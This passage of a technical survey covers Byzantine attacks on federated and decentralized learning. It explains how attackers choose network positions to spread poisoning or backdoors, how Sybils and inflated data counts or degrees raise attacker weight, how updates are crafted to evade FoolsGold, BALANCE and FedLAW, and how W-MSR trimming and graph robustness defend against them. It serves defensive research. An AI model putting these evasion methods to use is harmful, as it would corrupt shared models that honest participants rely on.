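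Gaucher and colleagues' *Spectral Heterogeneity* attack measures how far the honest models already differ along this vector and pushes each node further towards its own side. If the four nodes hold 1, 1, −1 and −1, Dissensus pushes them in proportion to 0, 2, −2 and 0, so it affects only the two middle nodes. Spectral Heterogeneity pushes them in proportion to 1.2, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.2. It pushes hardest at the ends, where honest gossip takes longest to correct the errors. In their tests, it was more disruptive than Dissensus against three of the four defences.

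To use it in full, the attackers need a link to every honest node. An attacker with few links has to choose them well.

### Choosing which nodes to compromise

Compromising the nodes with the most neighbours can concentrate the attack on the same honest nodes, because the best-connected nodes are often close together. *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) proposes spreading the attackers out. Its method, MaxSpAN-FL, builds a region around every node by adding the nearest nodes until the region's size equals the number of nodes in the network divided by the number of attackers. It picks the first attacker at random, then repeatedly adds the node whose region overlaps least with the regions of the attackers already chosen. In a variant, the attackers may then move to better-connected neighbours.

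Gabrielli and Tolomei start from the averaging itself. Suppose each attacker adds the same vector v to its model in every round. Call the difference between a node's model with and without the attack its *drift*. If drift spreads only through averaging, then

new drift = W × drift + (W 1_B) v,

where W is the matrix of mixing weights and 1_B is a list with 1 for each attacker and 0 for everyone else. Entry i of W 1_B is node i's attacker weight, δ_i. Starting from zero, the drift after T rounds is

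(W + W² + … + W^T) 1_B v.

The first term is the direct attacker weight. The second covers attackers that reach a node in two steps, for example through an honest neighbour, and so on up to T steps. *Byzantine Placement Influence* (BPI) is the average of this total over the honest nodes:

Φ_T = (1/|H|) Σ_(honest i) Σ_(t = 1 to T) (W^t 1_B)_i,

where |H| is the number of honest nodes. A score of 1.2 means that, in this linear model, the honest nodes drift by 1.2 times v on average.

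Take five nodes in a line, numbered 1 to 5, with Metropolis weights and three rounds:

| Attackers at | BPI |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.52 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.85 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.09 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.21 |

Nodes 2, 3 and 4 are the best positions for a single attacker, but 2 and 3 make a poor pair because much of their weight goes to each other. Under the Metropolis rule, each attacker's outgoing weights sum to one for any number of steps, and any weight that does not reach honest nodes goes to attackers. The best placement therefore sends the least weight to the attackers themselves. Well-connected attackers have low weights on themselves, and spread-out attackers send little weight to one another.

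There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five nodes out of 50, so Gabrielli and Tolomei search step by step. They add the attacker that raises the score most until they have enough, then swap single attackers for honest nodes as long as this raises the score further. In the line, this search first picks node 3, then an end node, and after two swaps reaches nodes 2 and 4, the best pair.

The linear model leaves out the gradients that pull honest nodes' models back, the differences between nodes' data and any filtering of messages. It also assumes all the attackers push in the same direction, so it does not describe attacks that split the network. Finally, it assumes the attackers keep averaging. In plain gossip, the position of the attacker described earlier, which never updates, affects only how quickly the honest nodes reach its value.

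### Results with plain averaging

Gabrielli and Tolomei tested placements on 50 nodes, five of them malicious, that trained a small neural network on handwritten digits for 30 rounds. All nodes drew their data from the same distribution and used Metropolis weights. The six kinds of network had similar numbers of links, with four or five neighbours per node on average:

- *ring of cliques*: ten groups of five, with one link between consecutive groups
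- *dragonfly*: the same groups with more links between them
- *scale-free*: a few hubs and many nodes with few links
- *communities*: five loosely connected groups with uneven numbers of links
- *core–periphery*: ten densely connected nodes and 40 sparsely connected ones
- *random geometric*: nodes scattered over a square, with links between those close together

In the first attack, each attacker added a vector 64 times as long as its own model at the start, and all the vectors pointed in the same random direction. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the honest nodes lost, averaged over five runs. "Optimised" is the BPI search with swaps.

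| Network | Random | Most neighbours | Spread out (MaxSpAN-FL) | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of cliques | 18.2 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| Dragonfly | 19.8 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| Scale-free | 14.1 | 19.6 | 17.1 | 20.5 |
| Communities | 16.1 | 20.6 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
| Core–periphery | 13.1 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 20.8 |
| Random geometric | 15.2 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 20.6 |

Averaged over the six networks, the honest nodes lost 20.9 points under optimised placement and 16.1 under random placement. But an attacker who picked the better simple method for each network would do almost as well as the optimiser, usually within about one point. BPI's advantage is that it works on every network, so the attacker doesn't have to know which method suits each one. The wrong method can do less damage than random placement. On the random geometric networks, the honest nodes lost only 9.1 points when the attackers'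 positions were chosen by eigenvector centrality, which favours nodes with well-connected neighbours.

The attackers' positions mattered more when they planted a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a model misclassify inputs carrying a certain mark. The attackers put a white square on a fifth of their training images, labelled those images 0 and otherwise trained normally. The next table shows the percentage of marked test images that honest nodes' models classified as 0.

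| Network | Random | Most neighbours | Spread out (MaxSpAN-FL) | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of cliques | 38.6 | 37.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Dragonfly | 41.4 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Scale-free | 19.7 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| Communities | 27.2 | 56.0 | 29.7 | 64.7 |
| Core–periphery | 17.0 | 50.4 | 31.9 | 60.6 |
| Random geometric | 32.3 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

This test is more informative because the linear model assumes that attackers add a fixed vector, and here they do not. The larger effect also makes sense, because a backdoor weakens as it passes through honest nodes that train on clean data and may not reach distant ones, whereas a vector 64 times the length of a model is hard to dilute.

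#### Smaller effects in other studies

Piaseczny and colleagues got mixed results from spreading attackers out. They trained 25 nodes to recognise clothing, with five attackers that distorted their training images to increase the error. In geometric networks, the honest nodes' final accuracy was 20.6% under MaxSpAN-FL, 19.9% under the hopping variant and 21.4% with random placement. Spreading the attackers out therefore made little difference to the final accuracy, though it reduced accuracy sooner. In networks with hubs, placing the attackers at central nodes worked best.

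Placement hardly mattered in Erdős–Rényi networks, where every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. Nodes in these networks have similar numbers of neighbours and short paths to one another. Piaseczny and colleagues report that the hopping variant beat the next-best strategy by 679% in one geometric setting, with two attackers among 25 nodes. An advantage that large suggests the other strategies did little damage there.

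With longer training, the attackers' positions may mainly affect how quickly an attack succeeds. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, placed three attackers among 60 nodes. When the models had reached 90% to 93% accuracy on clean images, attackers at central nodes were generally about twice as successful as randomly placed ones. By the time accuracy reached 97%, the backdoor worked very well with every placement.

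The arithmetic behind BPI supports the same conclusion. With Metropolis weights in a connected network of n nodes, every entry of W^t approaches 1/n as t grows. Once the attackers' influence has had time to spread, it therefore adds nearly the same amount at every node, wherever the attackers are. A good position helps their influence spread sooner, which matters most when training is short or the influence fades as it spreads.

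### Placement against the BALANCE defence

BALANCE, a defence that Fang and colleagues introduced, has each node accept a neighbour's model only if it is close to the node's own. In round t of T, node i accepts model x_j if

‖x_i − x_j‖ ≤ γ e^(−κt/T) ‖x_i‖.

The node averages the models it accepts and combines the result with its own. The limit shrinks during training because honest models should grow more alike.

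Gabrielli and Tolomei took two 20-node networks from Fang and colleagues' tests, a ring and an Erdős–Rényi network, and kept the number of attackers at four. They compared the attackers' original positions with optimised ones under the backdoor attack.

| Network | Backdoor success, original positions | Backdoor success, optimised positions |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | 39.2% | 99.8% |
| Ring | 16.0% | 82.4% |

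Only the attackers' positions changed, so placement caused the difference. Placement mattered even in an Erdős–Rényi network, the type where Piaseczny and colleagues saw little effect, though this result comes from one small network and a different attack. The backdoor was sometimes more successful under BALANCE than under plain averaging. Gabrielli and Tolomei suggest that filtering can increase the influence of malicious models that stay within its limit, relative to other neighbours' models.

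The test used much looser settings than Fang and colleagues' defaults, however:

| | Default settings | Placement test |
|---|---|---|
| Largest accepted distance at the start, relative to the node's own model | 30% | 150% |
| Largest accepted distance at the end | 11% | 91% |
| Weight on the node's own model | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Two models of equal length that point in unrelated directions are about 141% of that length apart. For roughly the first eighth of training, a node in the placement test would therefore accept a model unrelated to its own. Fang and colleagues found that BALANCE fails when γ is too large. The test is good evidence that the attackers' positions can decide whether a loosely set filter appears to work, but weak evidence that BALANCE fails at its default settings. A stricter limit might not stop the backdoor, since a model trained mostly on clean images can stay close to the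 honest models.

On the ring, unless all four attackers sit side by side, they also split the honest nodes into separate groups. Fang and colleagues' convergence guarantee assumes that the honest nodes remain connected. An optimised placement breaks this assumption, because it separates the attackers so that they don't waste weight on each other.

### Can attackers choose their positions?

Gabrielli and Tolomei assume that the attacker knows every link, that the network never changes and that any five nodes are equally easy to compromise. They leave open how an attacker would discover the links.

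An attacker may not need to see the whole network. Syros and colleagues tested one that could see only a fifth of the nodes, all within three links of a random starting point, and had to choose its victims among them. After long training, its backdoor succeeded 98% of the time, against 99% for an attacker with a full view. But random placement also worked well by then, so this is weak evidence about how much an attacker needs to know in a short attack. When all nodes had similar data, the attacker with the full view did better before training had converged.

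An attacker gains less from choosing its positions carefully if the network then changes. Piaseczny and colleagues removed nodes and links at random after the attacker had chosen its positions. In geometric networks, spreading the attackers out remained the best strategy, but the honest nodes' final accuracy under the hopping variant rose from 21.9% with few failures to 27.6% with many. In sparse networks with hubs, random placement led to the lowest final accuracy in all but the mildest setting.

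Attackers are probably limited more by which nodes they can access than by what they know about the network. An attacker who spreads malware gets the machines that are vulnerable, which may not be the central ones. Someone who plants a device in a sensor network can choose its location, but only among places they can reach.

In an open network, the attacker may not need to compromise anyone. Syros and colleagues note that it can join the network itself, with several identities if necessary. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022), which studies attacks on privacy, concludes that any user with enough connections can become as powerful an adversary as a central server if nothing limits how users connect. An attacker that can choose its neighbours can create a good position for itself.

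### Positions in published tests of defences

Gabrielli and Tolomei found no common practice for placing attackers when testing defences. Some researchers choose existing nodes at random or attach extra attackers to random honest nodes. Others fix the positions by hand or make the last few nodes on the list malicious. When the network isn't fully connected, the choice can make a defence look stronger than it is. It also makes results from different papers hard to compare, even when the share of attackers is the same.

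Random placement is still a reasonable test for accidental faults, or for attackers who take whatever machines they can get, but it does not match the usual Byzantine threat model. An experiment that lets attackers see every honest model but places them at random tests strong attackers only in average positions.

The number of links between attackers and honest nodes also matters. Fang and colleagues built three random networks, each with 20 nodes and four attackers, in which 16%, 22% and 32% of links joined an attacker to an honest node. Attacks generally did more damage as this share rose. Experimenters could make such tests easier to interpret by reporting the largest attacker weight at any honest node and how well connected the honest nodes are without the attackers. Guarantees for defences that limit attacker weight depend on these two quantities, and the guarantees hold for every placement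 of attackers that meets their conditions.

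## How can attackers gain weight they should not have?

Attackers can raise their weight without compromising more machines. A node or server calculates mixing weights from information that attackers can influence, such as the number of models it receives or the amount of data each participant declares. Because normalised weights sum to one, any weight the attackers gain reduces the honest nodes' share.

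### Fake identities

In a *Sybil attack*, one attacker joins under several names, and each false participant is a *Sybil*. Suppose a node averages six honest models, including its own, with uniform weights. An attacker posing as k nodes then gets k/(6 + k) of the weight. The third column shows how far each message must be from the honest average to move the node by 10.

| Identities | Attacker weight | Distance needed | Weight per identity with a fixed budget |
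|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 70 | 1/7 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 1/14 |
| 3 | 33% | 30 | 1/21 |
| 6 | 50% | 20 | 1/42 |

If each real participant has a fixed weight budget, an attacker gains nothing by adding identities. In the last column, the attacker's identities share a budget of 1/7, so their total weight is 1/7 however many there are. Merging attackers at fixed weights also leaves their total unchanged. Without a server, a node can instead set a budget for each link, so that all identities behind a link share its weight.

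Weight budgets are hard to enforce without knowing which names belong to the same participant. A budget per link does not help if the attacker can open new links, and a budget per participant requires identity checks. In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh mention CAPTCHAs and device-specific keys, but assume that the attacker can get round them. Strict budgets can also disadvantage honest participants, because an organisation that runs three nodes with different data gets the weight of one.

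A few Sybils can be enough if the attack has a narrow aim. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. The Sybils held images of 1s labelled as 7s. The final model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one Sybil and 96.2% with two. Two Sybils were a sixth of the clients, but they outnumbered the one honest client that had images of 1s.

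Sybils also break defences designed for a maximum number of attackers. In the later paper, Fung and colleagues added five Sybils to ten honest clients and kept training from meeting its usual stopping condition, which wasted everyone's computing time. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the inputs that Krum ranks best, prevented this when its attacker limit, f, exceeded the number of Sybils, but not when f was 2.

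#### FoolsGold

FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues propose, needs neither identity checks nor a limit on the number of attackers. It assumes that Sybils with a shared goal send updates that resemble one another more than honest updates do. The server sets the weights as follows:

1. It adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every two totals, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Parameters that matter most to the model's output count for more.
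3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, v_i. If v_j is larger than v_i, it multiplies client i's similarity to client j by v_i/v_j. This "pardoning" step protects honest clients that happen to resemble a Sybil.
4. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1, then divides all the results by the largest one. Call the result α.
5. It computes κ(ln[α/(1 − α)] + 0.5) and limits the answer to between 0 and 1. With the setting κ = 1, clients with α below 0.38 get no weight and those above 0.62 get full weight.

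Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and an honest client has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. Pardoning reduces the honest client's similarity to 0.3 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.1. Step 4 gives the honest client 0.9 and each Sybil 0.1, which become 1 and 0.11 after rescaling. The honest client ends up with full weight and the Sybils with none.

The same calculation goes wrong if the honest clients are the similar ones. If two honest clients have a similarity of 0.9 and a lone attacker has a similarity of 0.3 to each, the attacker gets full weight and the honest clients get none.

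*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), which introduces a defence called SybilWall, warns that honest nodes may have similar update histories, which leads to more false positives. Fung and colleagues found that five Sybils succeeded less than 1% of the time against ten honest clients, however similar the honest data were. But the attack's success rate does not measure how much weight honest clients lost. Their experiments also compared only the current round's updates by default. Random sampling makes these updates differ even between clients with similar data, but the differences average out when updates are summed over many rounds. In one test with a lone attacker on network-traffic data, FoolsGold penalised an honest client.

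Sybils can also avoid detection by varying their messages. If two sybils want to send the update a, one can send a + ζ and the other a − ζ, which still average to a. If ζ is as long as a and at right angles to it, the two messages have zero similarity, so FoolsGold does not detect them. In Fung and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, this attack succeeded when the server compared all the parameters. It failed when the server compared only the most important 10% or fewer, because the attackers had hidden ζ in parameters that hardly affected the model. Comparing only about 1% made honest clients look like colluders and reduced accuracy.

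An attacker can instead track how similar its Sybils' updates are to one another and send harmful updates only when the similarity is low. If it does so in a quarter of the rounds, it needs about four Sybils to match one honest client. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that enough Sybils can defeat FoolsGold this way, although the attacker has to guess how many it needs.

FoolsGold also can't detect a single attacker by similarity, and the suggested remedy, adding Multi-Krum with f = 1, brings back a limit on the number of attackers. The server must see every client's update, which rules out cryptographic methods that reveal only the sum. In a network without a server, each node can compare only its own neighbours. If an attacker places one Sybil next to each honest node, no honest node has two Sybils to compare.

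### Overstated data

Federated Averaging gives client i the weight n_i / Σ_j n_j, where n_i is the client's number of training examples (Gafni, Shlezinger and colleagues, *Federated Learning*, 2021). The server has no access to the data, so it has to rely on the example counts that clients declare.

Suppose ten clients have 1,000 examples each, and one of them is an attacker. Its proper weight is 10%. Declaring 9,000 examples raises its weight to 50%, and declaring a million raises it to 99%. Checking the count might not help, because the attacker can copy its examples until it really has that many, as Fung and colleagues point out.

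In *Towards Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2022) tested an attack in which a single client declared 10 million examples and always returned the server's model with its signs reversed. The training set in their digit experiment had 60,000 images, so the attacker had over 99% of the weight. Accuracy fell below random guessing even when the server used a median or trimmed mean.

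#### Capping declared sizes

The defence by Portnoy and colleagues caps each client's declared dataset size at U. The server chooses α, the largest share of clients that might be malicious, and α*, the largest share of the total weight that they may hold. It then picks the highest U for which the fraction α of clients with the largest declared sizes holds at most α* of the total weight. Portnoy and colleagues prove that no other way of reducing the declared sizes meets this limit while removing fewer examples.

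Suppose ten clients declare 7,000, 1,000, 400, 400, 300, 300, 200, 200, 100 and 100 examples, and no group of possible attackers is allowed to hold more than half the weight.

| Attackers allowed for | Cap | Largest client's weight |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | 70% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 25% |

If the server allows for one attacker, the cap is 3,000 because the other nine clients declare 3,000 in total. The largest client could declare 7 million and still get only half the weight. But if its declaration is true, the cap discards real information, and it discards more if the server allows for two attackers.

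In their experiments, Portnoy and colleagues set α to 10% and α* to 50%. Without attackers, capping was about as accurate as using the true sizes, while ignoring sizes reduced accuracy, especially with the median. When 10% of participants were attackers, each declaring a million examples, the median and trimmed mean remained stable under the cap, but the plain mean did not, because capped attackers can still hold up to half the weight. When the plain mean was used on the digits data, equal weights did better than capping in most of the attacks and were sometimes the only option that worked.

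A limit of 50% leaves little margin. In the skin-image data that Malkani studied, one medical centre held 53.4% of the examples, and allowing for one attacker would reduce that centre's weight only to 50%.

Fake identities can make the cap useless. Suppose the attacker in the table joins twice and declares 7 million examples each time, while the server still allows for one attacker. Each identity has just under half the total, so the server meets the limit without capping either one, and together they give the attacker nearly all the weight. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) accordingly requires both the attackers' share of the clients and their share of the examples to be small.

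#### The "weight attack"

A client can also lie by claiming a normal amount of data when it has very little. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) call both kinds of lie a "weight attack" in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, but they test only this one because an unusually large claim would attract attention. They trained 20 clients on small photographs. Each honest client had 2,500 images and each attacker had 100, but all got equal weight.

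When half the clients were malicious, they had 4% of the images but 50% of the weight. Accuracy fell to about 20% under Multi-Krum and FABA. It fell by about 10 percentage points under the median and under Zeno, which scores updates on a small clean dataset held by the server. With 40% attackers, the attack reduced accuracy under Multi-Krum and FABA by about 20 points, whereas flipping labels or reversing the model's signs reduced it by only 2 to 5 points.

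These attackers would have had the same weight if the server had ignored data sizes. The experiment therefore shows how much harm poorly trained models can do at equal weight, but provides little evidence about the effect of inflated data sizes. A cap on declared sizes would not help, because they all look normal. Testing each update on clean data might help, but the server would need suitable data.

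### Misreported degrees

Node i gives its neighbour j the Metropolis weight 1/(1 + max(d_i, d_j)), where d_i is its own degree and d_j is the degree that j reports. An attacker that overstates its degree can only lower its own weight. Understating it raises the weight if the attacker has more neighbours than node i, but the weight cannot exceed 1/(1 + d_i), because node i knows its own degree.

In the ring of twenty honest nodes, the attacker can raise its weight at every node from 1/21 to 1/4 by claiming a degree of 3 or less. An attacker that lies about its degree can therefore get at most the weight it would have had under uniform weighting.

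Attackers can also raise an honest node's real degree. Suppose two linked honest nodes have five neighbours each, so each gives the other a weight of 1/6. If six Sybils link to one of them, its degree rises to 11 and the weight between the two honest nodes falls to 1/12 in both directions, so even the node with no Sybils learns less from its honest neighbour.

#### Checking a reported degree

A node can ask its other neighbours whether they are linked to the attacker. In the ring, both honest neighbours are, so the node counts their links and its own and confirms a degree of 3. It then accepts a claim of 3, which only reports from nodes farther away would expose.

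Attackers can abuse these reports too. If a node counts every link that either end reports, attackers can invent links to honest nodes, which makes those nodes look better connected and lowers their weight. If both ends must confirm a link, an attacker can deny its links. One solution is to have both nodes sign a record when they set up a link, so that the honest node can later prove the link exists. But sharing these records would reveal the network's layout, which would help attackers choose their positions.

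A designer can avoid degree reports by giving every link the same fixed weight, small enough for the best-connected node. In the ring with its attacker, this would lower the weight of honest links from 1/4 to 1/21, the same as the attacker's, so the attacker would again count for as much as an honest neighbour. Fixed weights therefore slow honest learning as well as the attack, whereas truthful Metropolis weights reduce only the attacker's influence.

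None of this controls the weights that attackers give to others. In *Resilient Learning-Based Control for Synchronization of Passive Multi-Agent Systems under Attack*, Rahnama and Antsaklis (2017) study attackers that alter these weights as well as their messages. The attacker described earlier, which never updates, is an extreme case.

### Weights based on trust

Some defences give more weight to participants that appear trustworthy. FLTrust, for example, bases each update's weight on its cosine similarity to an update the server computes from its own clean data, and gives no weight to updates that point away from the server's.

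An attacker can gain a high weight by imitating the correct gradient. Suppose it sends that gradient plus a harmful shift at right angles to it, half as long as the gradient. The cosine similarity between this update and the correct gradient is 1/√(1 + 0.25), or 0.89. An honest client whose random error is at right angles to the gradient and equally long has a similarity of only 0.71. A defence that weights updates by similarity therefore gives the attacker more weight than the honest client. Cosine similarity also ignores length, and Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *SI-ChainFL* that an update can match the global gradient's direction and still do harm. Such a defence has to limit length separately.

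Imitation also limits the damage, because the attacker has to stay close to the right direction.

#### Vouching for one another

If participants rate each other, attackers can raise one another's ratings. Suppose six honest nodes and four attackers rate one another, and each node's weight is proportional to its average rating. Every honest node correctly gives 1 to honest nodes and 0 to attackers, and the attackers do the opposite. An honest node's average is 5/9 and an attacker's is 3/9, so the attackers together get 29% of the weight even though every honest node has identified them. If the attackers added two fake identities (Sybils), their share would rise to 50%.

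A node can prevent this by using only its own observations, but then it can't learn from other nodes' experience and has little evidence about new neighbours. SI-ChainFL instead has validation nodes measure each client's contribution by estimating its *Shapley value*, the average improvement from adding that client to every possible group of the others. With 20 clients there are about a million groups, so the method approximates the value by clustering clients. Contribution scores also influence which nodes validate later, so attackers who score well early could help judge others.

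### Weights learned from losses

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) introduces FedLAW, in which the server looks for the model and weights that together minimise Σ_i w_i f_i, where w_i is client i's weight and f_i is its loss. No client's weight may exceed t, and at most s clients may have non-zero weight.

With ten clients, up to four of them malicious, the server could set t = 1/6 and s = 6. Six clients must then have a weight of 1/6 each, and the rest zero. Since t caps each client's weight but not the attackers' combined weight, all four attackers would hold two-thirds of the weight if the server selected them. A larger t allows unequal weights.

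Each round has two exchanges. Clients first send their gradients, and the server uses the old weights to calculate a trial model. Clients then report their losses and gradients at the trial model. The server gives each client the score

w_i + αβ Σ_j w_j (g_i · g̃_j) − β f_i,

where α and β are the step sizes for the model and the weights, g_i is client i's first gradient and g̃_j is client j's gradient at the trial model. It keeps the s highest scores and adjusts them to the nearest weights that satisfy the cap and sum to one.

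Attackers can exploit both the gradients and the losses. They can raise one another's scores by sending identical gradients. Suppose all ten clients start with a weight of 1/10 and send gradients of length 1, and the honest gradients have products of 0.2 with one another and 0 with the attackers' gradients. The sum in the formula is then 0.2 for an honest client and 0.4 for an attacker. With α = 0.1, this advantage has the same effect as reporting a loss 0.02 lower. If honest losses are around 1, an attacker that reports a loss of zero gains fifty times as much.

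Parsa and colleagues' main guarantee covers false gradients no longer than the longest honest one, a limit the server can enforce by clipping. It requires at least 2b + 2 clients, where b is the number of attackers. The remaining error grows with how much gradients and losses differ among honest clients. A separate theorem extends the result to attackers that also report false losses.

FedLAW was tested with 200 clients, 10% to 40% of them malicious, on digit images and small photographs. With 40% attackers on the photographs, it reached 70.5% accuracy against flipped labels, compared with 62.2% for the best rival. Against reversed gradients, with more uneven data, it reached 59.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best rival. Against the A Little Is Enough attack, it did about as well as the strongest rivals. These results suggest that learned weights can work well even when honest clients differ,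 but an attacker that designs its gradients and losses around the scoring formula is a harder test than flipped labels.

FedLAW needs twice as many exchanges per round as ordinary federated learning, though Parsa and colleagues found that faster progress can make up for this. The server also has to choose s and t based on the expected number of attackers. Because a high loss lowers a client's score, an honest client with unusual or difficult data may lose weight to an attacker that reports a low loss.

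## How do defences that count attackers work?

A node can protect itself without identifying the attackers if it knows how many there might be. The best-studied rule for doing this is W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), the trimming rule described earlier. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (Zhang and Sundaram, 2011) developed it from older rules for fully connected networks. A node needs only its neighbours' values and the limit F. F is hard to choose when nobody knows the number of attackers, as a later section discusses.

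### Trimming a single number

In each round of W-MSR, a node removes up to F of the received values above its own, starting with the largest, and up to F of those below, starting with the smallest. It then rescales the remaining weights, including the one on its own value, to sum to one, and takes the weighted average.

Suppose a node holds 5 and its neighbours send 4, 6, 7, 100 and 100, with the last two values coming from attackers. With equal weights, a plain average of all six values would be 37.

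| Setting | Removed | Kept | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 1, two attackers | 4 and one 100 | 5, 6, 7, 100 | 29.5 |
| F = 2, two attackers | 4 and both 100s | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| F = 1, one attacker with double weight | 4 and the 100 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |

With F = 1, the node underestimates the number of attackers and trimming hardly helps, whereas it would remove a single attacker entirely. Trimming by weight (see the next section) would treat both cases the same way.

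Without rescaling, the node in the second row would keep its original weights of 1/6, and its new value would be (5 + 6 + 7)/6 = 3, which is lower than every honest value. Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) state in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* that the weights on the values a node keeps must sum to one, so they may have to change from round to round.

### Why the values stay in the honest range

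Suppose at most F of a node's neighbours are attackers, and the node keeps an attacker's value that is higher than its own. It must have removed F other values that were at least as high. At most F − 1 of those can have come from the other attackers, so at least one came from an honest neighbour. The attacker's value is therefore no higher than that honest value.

The same argument applies to low values, so everything the node keeps lies between the lowest and the highest honest value, and so does its average. This holds in any network, and also for point-to-point attackers, since it depends only on what one node receives.

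Attackers can still shift the result within the range of honest values. In the example with F = 2, the average of the four honest values is 5.5. The attackers raise the new value to 6 by sending high numbers, and could lower it to 4.5 by sending low ones. LeBlanc and colleagues argue that this is acceptable for sensors that measure the same thing, because any value among closely spaced honest readings is a reasonable estimate. Staying within the range is a weaker assurance when the honest nodes' models differ widely.

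### Well-connected networks that never agree

Agreement needs a separate guarantee, because nodes that never change their values also stay in the honest range. High connectivity does not provide this guarantee. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives the example of two cliques of equal size in which each node is also linked to one partner in the other clique.

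With ten nodes in each clique, every node has ten neighbours, and splitting the network requires removing at least ten nodes. This connectivity is enough for the methods described earlier, in which every node knows the whole layout, to overcome four broadcast attackers.

W-MSR fails here with F = 1, even without attackers. Suppose all nodes in one clique hold 0 and all nodes in the other hold 10. A node at 0 receives nine 0s and one 10, which it removes as the largest value above its own. A node at 10 likewise removes the only 0 it receives. No node ever changes its value, so the cliques never agree. Zhang and Sundaram build similar networks for larger F by giving nodes up to F links to the other clique.

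### Robust graphs

The two cliques have ten links between them, but no single node has more than one. W-MSR needs some individual node to have so many outside links that it cannot trim away everything it hears through them. Zhang and Sundaram express this in two definitions:

- A set of nodes is *r-reachable* if at least one node in it has r or more neighbours outside the set.
- A network is *r-robust* if, for any two non-empty sets with no nodes in common, at least one of the sets is r-reachable.

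The pair of cliques is only 1-robust, although its connectivity is 10.

#### Attackers in every neighbourhood

Zhang and Sundaram prove that W-MSR brings the honest nodes to agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and each honest node has at most F attackers among its neighbours (the F-local assumption). Robustness helps because, when some honest nodes hold the highest honest value and others hold the lowest, one of these two sets must contain a node with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its set.

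Suppose that node is in the highest set. At most F of its outside neighbours are attackers, so at least F + 1 are honest and hold lower values. The node discards at most F values lower than its own, so at least one honest lower value remains to pull it down. The full proof also covers nodes that are only close to the extremes, and it requires a minimum weight on every kept value so that the pulls don't shrink towards zero. The links may change over time, as long as the network is (2F + 1)-robust at least once in every fixed number of rounds.

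A network that is only 2F-robust can fail. In Zhang and Sundaram's example with F = 1, one node hears from two neighbours, an honest one and an attacker. Suppose the node holds 0, the honest neighbour holds 5 and the attacker always sends 0. The node removes the 5, the only value above its own, and stays at 0 for ever. A second attacker elsewhere in the network keeps another node at 10 in the same way.

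Some networks that are not (2F + 1)-robust still work, but no network can guarantee agreement unless it is at least (F + 1)-robust. Below that level, two groups can start at opposite extremes and never agree, because each trims away every value from outside the group.

#### A fixed total of broadcast attackers

LeBlanc and colleagues found an exact condition for networks with at most F attackers in total, where each attacker must broadcast the same values to all its neighbours. The condition uses a finer definition of robustness. A network is *(r, s)-robust* if, for every pair of non-empty sets with no nodes in common, the nodes with at least r neighbours outside their own set include every node in one of the sets, or at least s nodes from the two sets together.

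W-MSR then succeeds if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. Among F + 1 well-linked nodes, at least one is honest, and it has too many outside neighbours to trim them all.

A triangle shows why broadcasting matters. It is (2, 2)-robust, so it tolerates one broadcast attacker. Suppose the two honest nodes hold 0 and 10. If a point-to-point attacker keeps sending 0 to the first and 10 to the second, each honest node removes the other's value and never changes its own. A broadcast attacker has to send both nodes the same number. If it sends 5, for example, both nodes keep the 5 and move towards each other.

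| Attackers | Condition on the network | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| At most F near any honest node, either kind | (2F + 1)-robust | Sufficient |
| At most F near any honest node, either kind | (F + 1)-robust | Necessary, but not always enough |
| At most F in total, broadcast | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient |
| At most F in total, point-to-point | (2F + 1)-robust | Sufficient |

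Tekriwal and colleagues checked the third result in Coq, a program that verifies every step of a proof. They had to fill in missing steps and correct the placement of "for every" and "there exists" in the original theorem, but the result still holds.

#### Building a robust network

Every node in an r-robust network has at least r neighbours, so a highly robust network needs many links. Even a fully connected network of n nodes is only n/2-robust, rounded up. Meeting the (2F + 1) condition for F = 5 therefore requires at least 21 nodes, each with at least 11 neighbours.

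Checking whether an existing network is r-robust is also hard. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more, so no fast method for large networks is known or likely. Building a robust network is easier. Zhang and Sundaram show that a small r-robust network stays r-robust as nodes are added, provided each new node has links to any r existing ones. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* describes another design, a ring where each node receives values from the k nodes before it. The ring is at least k/2-robust, rounded up, whatever its length.

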